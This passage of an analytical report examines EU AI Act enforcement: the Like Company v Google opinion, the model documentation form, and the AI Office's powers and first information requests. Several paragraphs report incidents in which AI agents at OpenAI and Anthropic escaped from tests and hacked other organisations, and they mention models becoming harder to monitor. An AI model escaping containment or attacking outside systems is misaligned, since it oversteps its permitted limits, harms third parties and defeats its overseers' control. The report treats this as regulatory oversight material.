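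Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU, recommended on 3 November 2026 that it decline to answer the two questions about training. The Court's Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of press publications, which is what press publishers' special right covers. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had already called the case "factually murky". Hong reported for Courthouse News that Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that a language model might reproduce text from its training data, but said there was no evidence that Gemini had reproduced specific articles.

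A fuller summary could have given the Hungarian court evidence beyond Like Company's suspicion. If Google had collected the articles with its own crawler, a complete list of domains would have shown that it had trained on content from Like Company's sites. If the articles had come from Common Crawl, the version number would have let Like Company look for them in the archive, although Google might still have filtered them out before training.

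The current template would have been less useful, because Like Company's sites might not be in the top 10% of domains, and even a listed domain would not identify the articles that Google used. The models in the case are also older than the duty to publish a summary, so none is due for them yet. No summary could overcome Szpunar's second reason, because it concerns the scope of the publisher's right. Like Company would need to rely on a different right, such as copyright in the articles, and might then have to show that it had opted out of text and data mining.

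Like Company has a better chance with its complaint about the chatbot's answers. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) accepts that Gemini presumably used the company's articles to answer questions, and advises the Court that retrieving and reusing press articles in this way can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. A publisher can look for such use by questioning the chatbot. The summary would not help, because the template does not require providers to say anything about the articles their models retrieve.

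## The model documentation form and the first enforcement steps

The public training summary covers only a model's data. Article 53(1) of the AI Act also requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write two accounts of the whole model. It does not have to publish either. Under point (a), the provider must keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. It must give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, and Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Under point (b), the provider must give downstream providers, such as the firm that built its CV program on another company's model, enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. Annex XII lists what they receive.

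The Code of Practice combines the two accounts in one form. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page reproduces the relevant part of the Code, in which signatories commit to three measures:

1. They record all the information in the form by the time the model goes on the market, keep it up to date, and keep old versions until ten years after the release.
2. They give downstream providers their part of the information, answer their further questions within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, and answer the AI Office by the deadline it sets.
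3. They check the quality of the information, protect it from unintended changes and keep it as evidence of compliance.

The provider does this checking itself, and nobody outside the company has to approve the form.

### Contents of the form

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has eight groups of fields, and ticks beside each field show who may receive the answer.

| Fields | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
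|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model name, release dates, any earlier model it modifies, proof of authenticity | The same | The same, without the proof of authenticity |
| Architecture | Type of architecture, reasons for the design, inputs and outputs, number of parameters | A range for the number of parameters | A range, and no reasons for the design |
| Distribution | Channels, level of access, licence | The same | Channels and types of licence open to them |
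| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable kinds of system | The same | The same, plus technical instructions for building on the model |
| Training process | Main stages and techniques, reasons for key choices | The same | Nothing |
| Data | Types, origin, amount, selection, cleaning, checks for illegal content and bias | The same, with a rounder figure for the amount | Types, broad categories of origin, cleaning |
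| Compute | Training time and amount of computation | Ranges or orders of magnitude | Nothing |
| Energy | Energy used in training, computation needed to run the model | The same | Nothing |

Downstream providers should receive the information in their column of the form without having to ask. The AI Office has to request information, must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs at the time. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. A provider could therefore fill in the whole form and never show it to any authority.

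The form is strongest where it requires numbers. Providers must now record, for the authorities, how much computing power and energy they used to train a model. AI21 Labs stopped publishing these figures in 2025. The recommended lengths for the form's written descriptions total only about 3,000 words, roughly a ninth of the length of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

The form also has no field for test results or known limits, although Mitchell and colleagues wanted these most and Article 53(1)(a) mentions evaluation results. The Code's safety chapter contains a separate commitment to document evaluations, but it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most advanced models.

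The CV firm must assess in its own Annex IV file whether its program could discriminate, but the field on how the model provider looked for bias in its training data goes only to authorities. The firm can ask the provider for further information it needs to meet its duties, but the provider can object that the answer would reveal trade secrets.

### Open-source models and companies outside the Code

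Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and meet the Act's conditions do not have to write either account, unless the model has systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary. The exemption is reasonable for facts that anyone can establish by downloading the model, such as its size. It is harder to justify for the training process and energy use, which people cannot learn by downloading it.

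The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is not among them, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. In July 2025 Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation.

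Article 53 still applies to both companies, even though they stayed out of the Code. Each must show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code should expect more requests for information and more detailed questions, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

### From a request to a fine

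Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had four powers over model providers:

1. **Request for information (Article 91).** It can demand documents and answers by a deadline.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** It can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
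4. **Fines (Article 101).** It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for a provider that breaches its duties, ignores a request, gives a false or misleading answer, refuses access to a model or disregards a corrective measure. The rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, set a lower maximum for such answers.

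No one can compare a provider's statement with the model until the second step. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may then demand access to the source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that host the model. It may ask for everything the provider's own employees can see, and order the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

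With that access, an evaluator could count the parameters and compare the total with the form. Other entries are harder to check, because a finished model does not show how much energy its training used or where every document came from. The regulation's list of kinds of access does not mention training data, although the list is open-ended. For these entries, the AI Office would mostly depend on records it obtains from the provider under Article 91.

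According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a model's compliance if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. A form with obvious omissions easily meets that condition, but a complete and plausible form with false entries may not look insufficient. For models with systemic risk, the AI Office may also conduct evaluations to investigate the risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

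Before fining a provider, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information.

### The requests since August 2026

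The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

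Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv about two sets of questions. The Commission sent one set to certain developers of the most advanced models, asking how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said some developers received no such request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

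The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies and covered how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have drafted their documentation by now. No public information shows whether the Office has demanded a completed form from anyone.

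The next requests concerned incidents during the summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

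OpenAI and Anthropic have replied, but their replies are not public. A Commission spokesperson said in early December that the Commission was still assessing them, and unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026 the Commission has announced no evaluation under Article 92, no corrective measure and no fine against a model provider.

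The requests already go further than the voluntary regime did, because the AI Office has legally obliged two of the largest developers to add to accounts that it considered inadequate. The companies have had to explain themselves and the AI Office has questioned them, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but it has yet to pass judgement or impose any consequences.

### Staff, complaints and procedure

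A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

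The AI Accountability Lab's December list covers 126 training summaries, including both published and missing ones. A team of 36 could read that many forms but closely examine only a few of the models.

The AI Office has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who will support the testing of models. The AI Office has also opened three channels for reports of possible breaches:

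- People who work with a provider can use a confidential whistleblower tool.
- Downstream providers can report the provider of a model they build on.
- Anyone can complain about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, but this tool does not cover the models themselves.

The downstream channel covers technical documentation and the information that downstream providers should receive, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The CV firm could use it if the model provider withheld the column of the form meant for downstream providers. The whistleblower tool may be more useful for exposing false entries, because the model provider's employees are the people most likely to notice them. The public cannot see the form, and a downstream provider sees only part of it.

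*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes further procedural rules that the Commission published in draft in October. They apply to AI systems rather than models, specifically systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

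### The dispute over enforcement

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says its AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical dialogue with providers, and that it keeps its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, and the Commission says the talks improve how providers assess and reduce risks. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier also warned that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

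In a private dialogue, however, a company chooses what to offer, and outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office asked good questions. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases partly support the Commission, because the AI Office noticed that the voluntary documents were inadequate and moved to a formal request. But those incidents were already public, and the AI Office has yet to show that it can find a false statement nobody else has noticed.

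Providers worry about the work involved, their trade secrets and unclear rules. Mätzler says the AI Office's first letters, titled "Simple request for information", were not so simple. The form itself requires only modest work from a company that can train a large model, and the Commission argues that signing the Code is a less burdensome and more certain way to show compliance than the alternatives. The Act requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential, and the July regulation protects business secrets even when the Commission shows its evidence to a company under investigation.

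The complaint about legal certainty is stronger. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin cites lawyers who therefore doubt that the Act covers the incidents, while Stanciuc reports an opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could struggle to defend a fine in court, however poor the companies' answers were. Not everyone in the industry opposes enforcement, though. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained in July that Europe had stayed silent about the OpenAI incident.

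Civil society groups want the Commission to use all its powers. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they asked for the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those on computing power and test results, and for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise a similar letter in July, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

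Four months without a fine is too short a period to show that enforcement is weak. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X and other platforms within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but fined nobody in the first year. The team enforcing that law was larger than the AI Office and had experience from competition cases, so the AI Office may move more slowly. The AI Office also faces political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences.

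In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office judges compliance by definitions and criteria that providers largely set themselves. More staff and more fines would not address her objection. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious, since it risks overstating a danger rather than missing one, and OpenAI disclosed it. But OpenAI presents it as an ordinary part of the method, and another company could choose differently and report a lower score for a similar model.

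The documentation form has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Unless the Commission adopts a standard method for measuring computation and energy, each provider chooses and describes its own, so two providers could honestly report different figures for the same training run.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life when developers make such judgements, and require each provider to state what it decided and why. The AI Office could then compare companies and challenge the outliers. This would make the choices visible, but providers would still write the explanations, and someone would have to check them. The Commission can reply that it already doesn't have to rely on providers' tests, because Article 92 lets its evaluators design their own, but that reply will be more convincing once they have evaluated a model.
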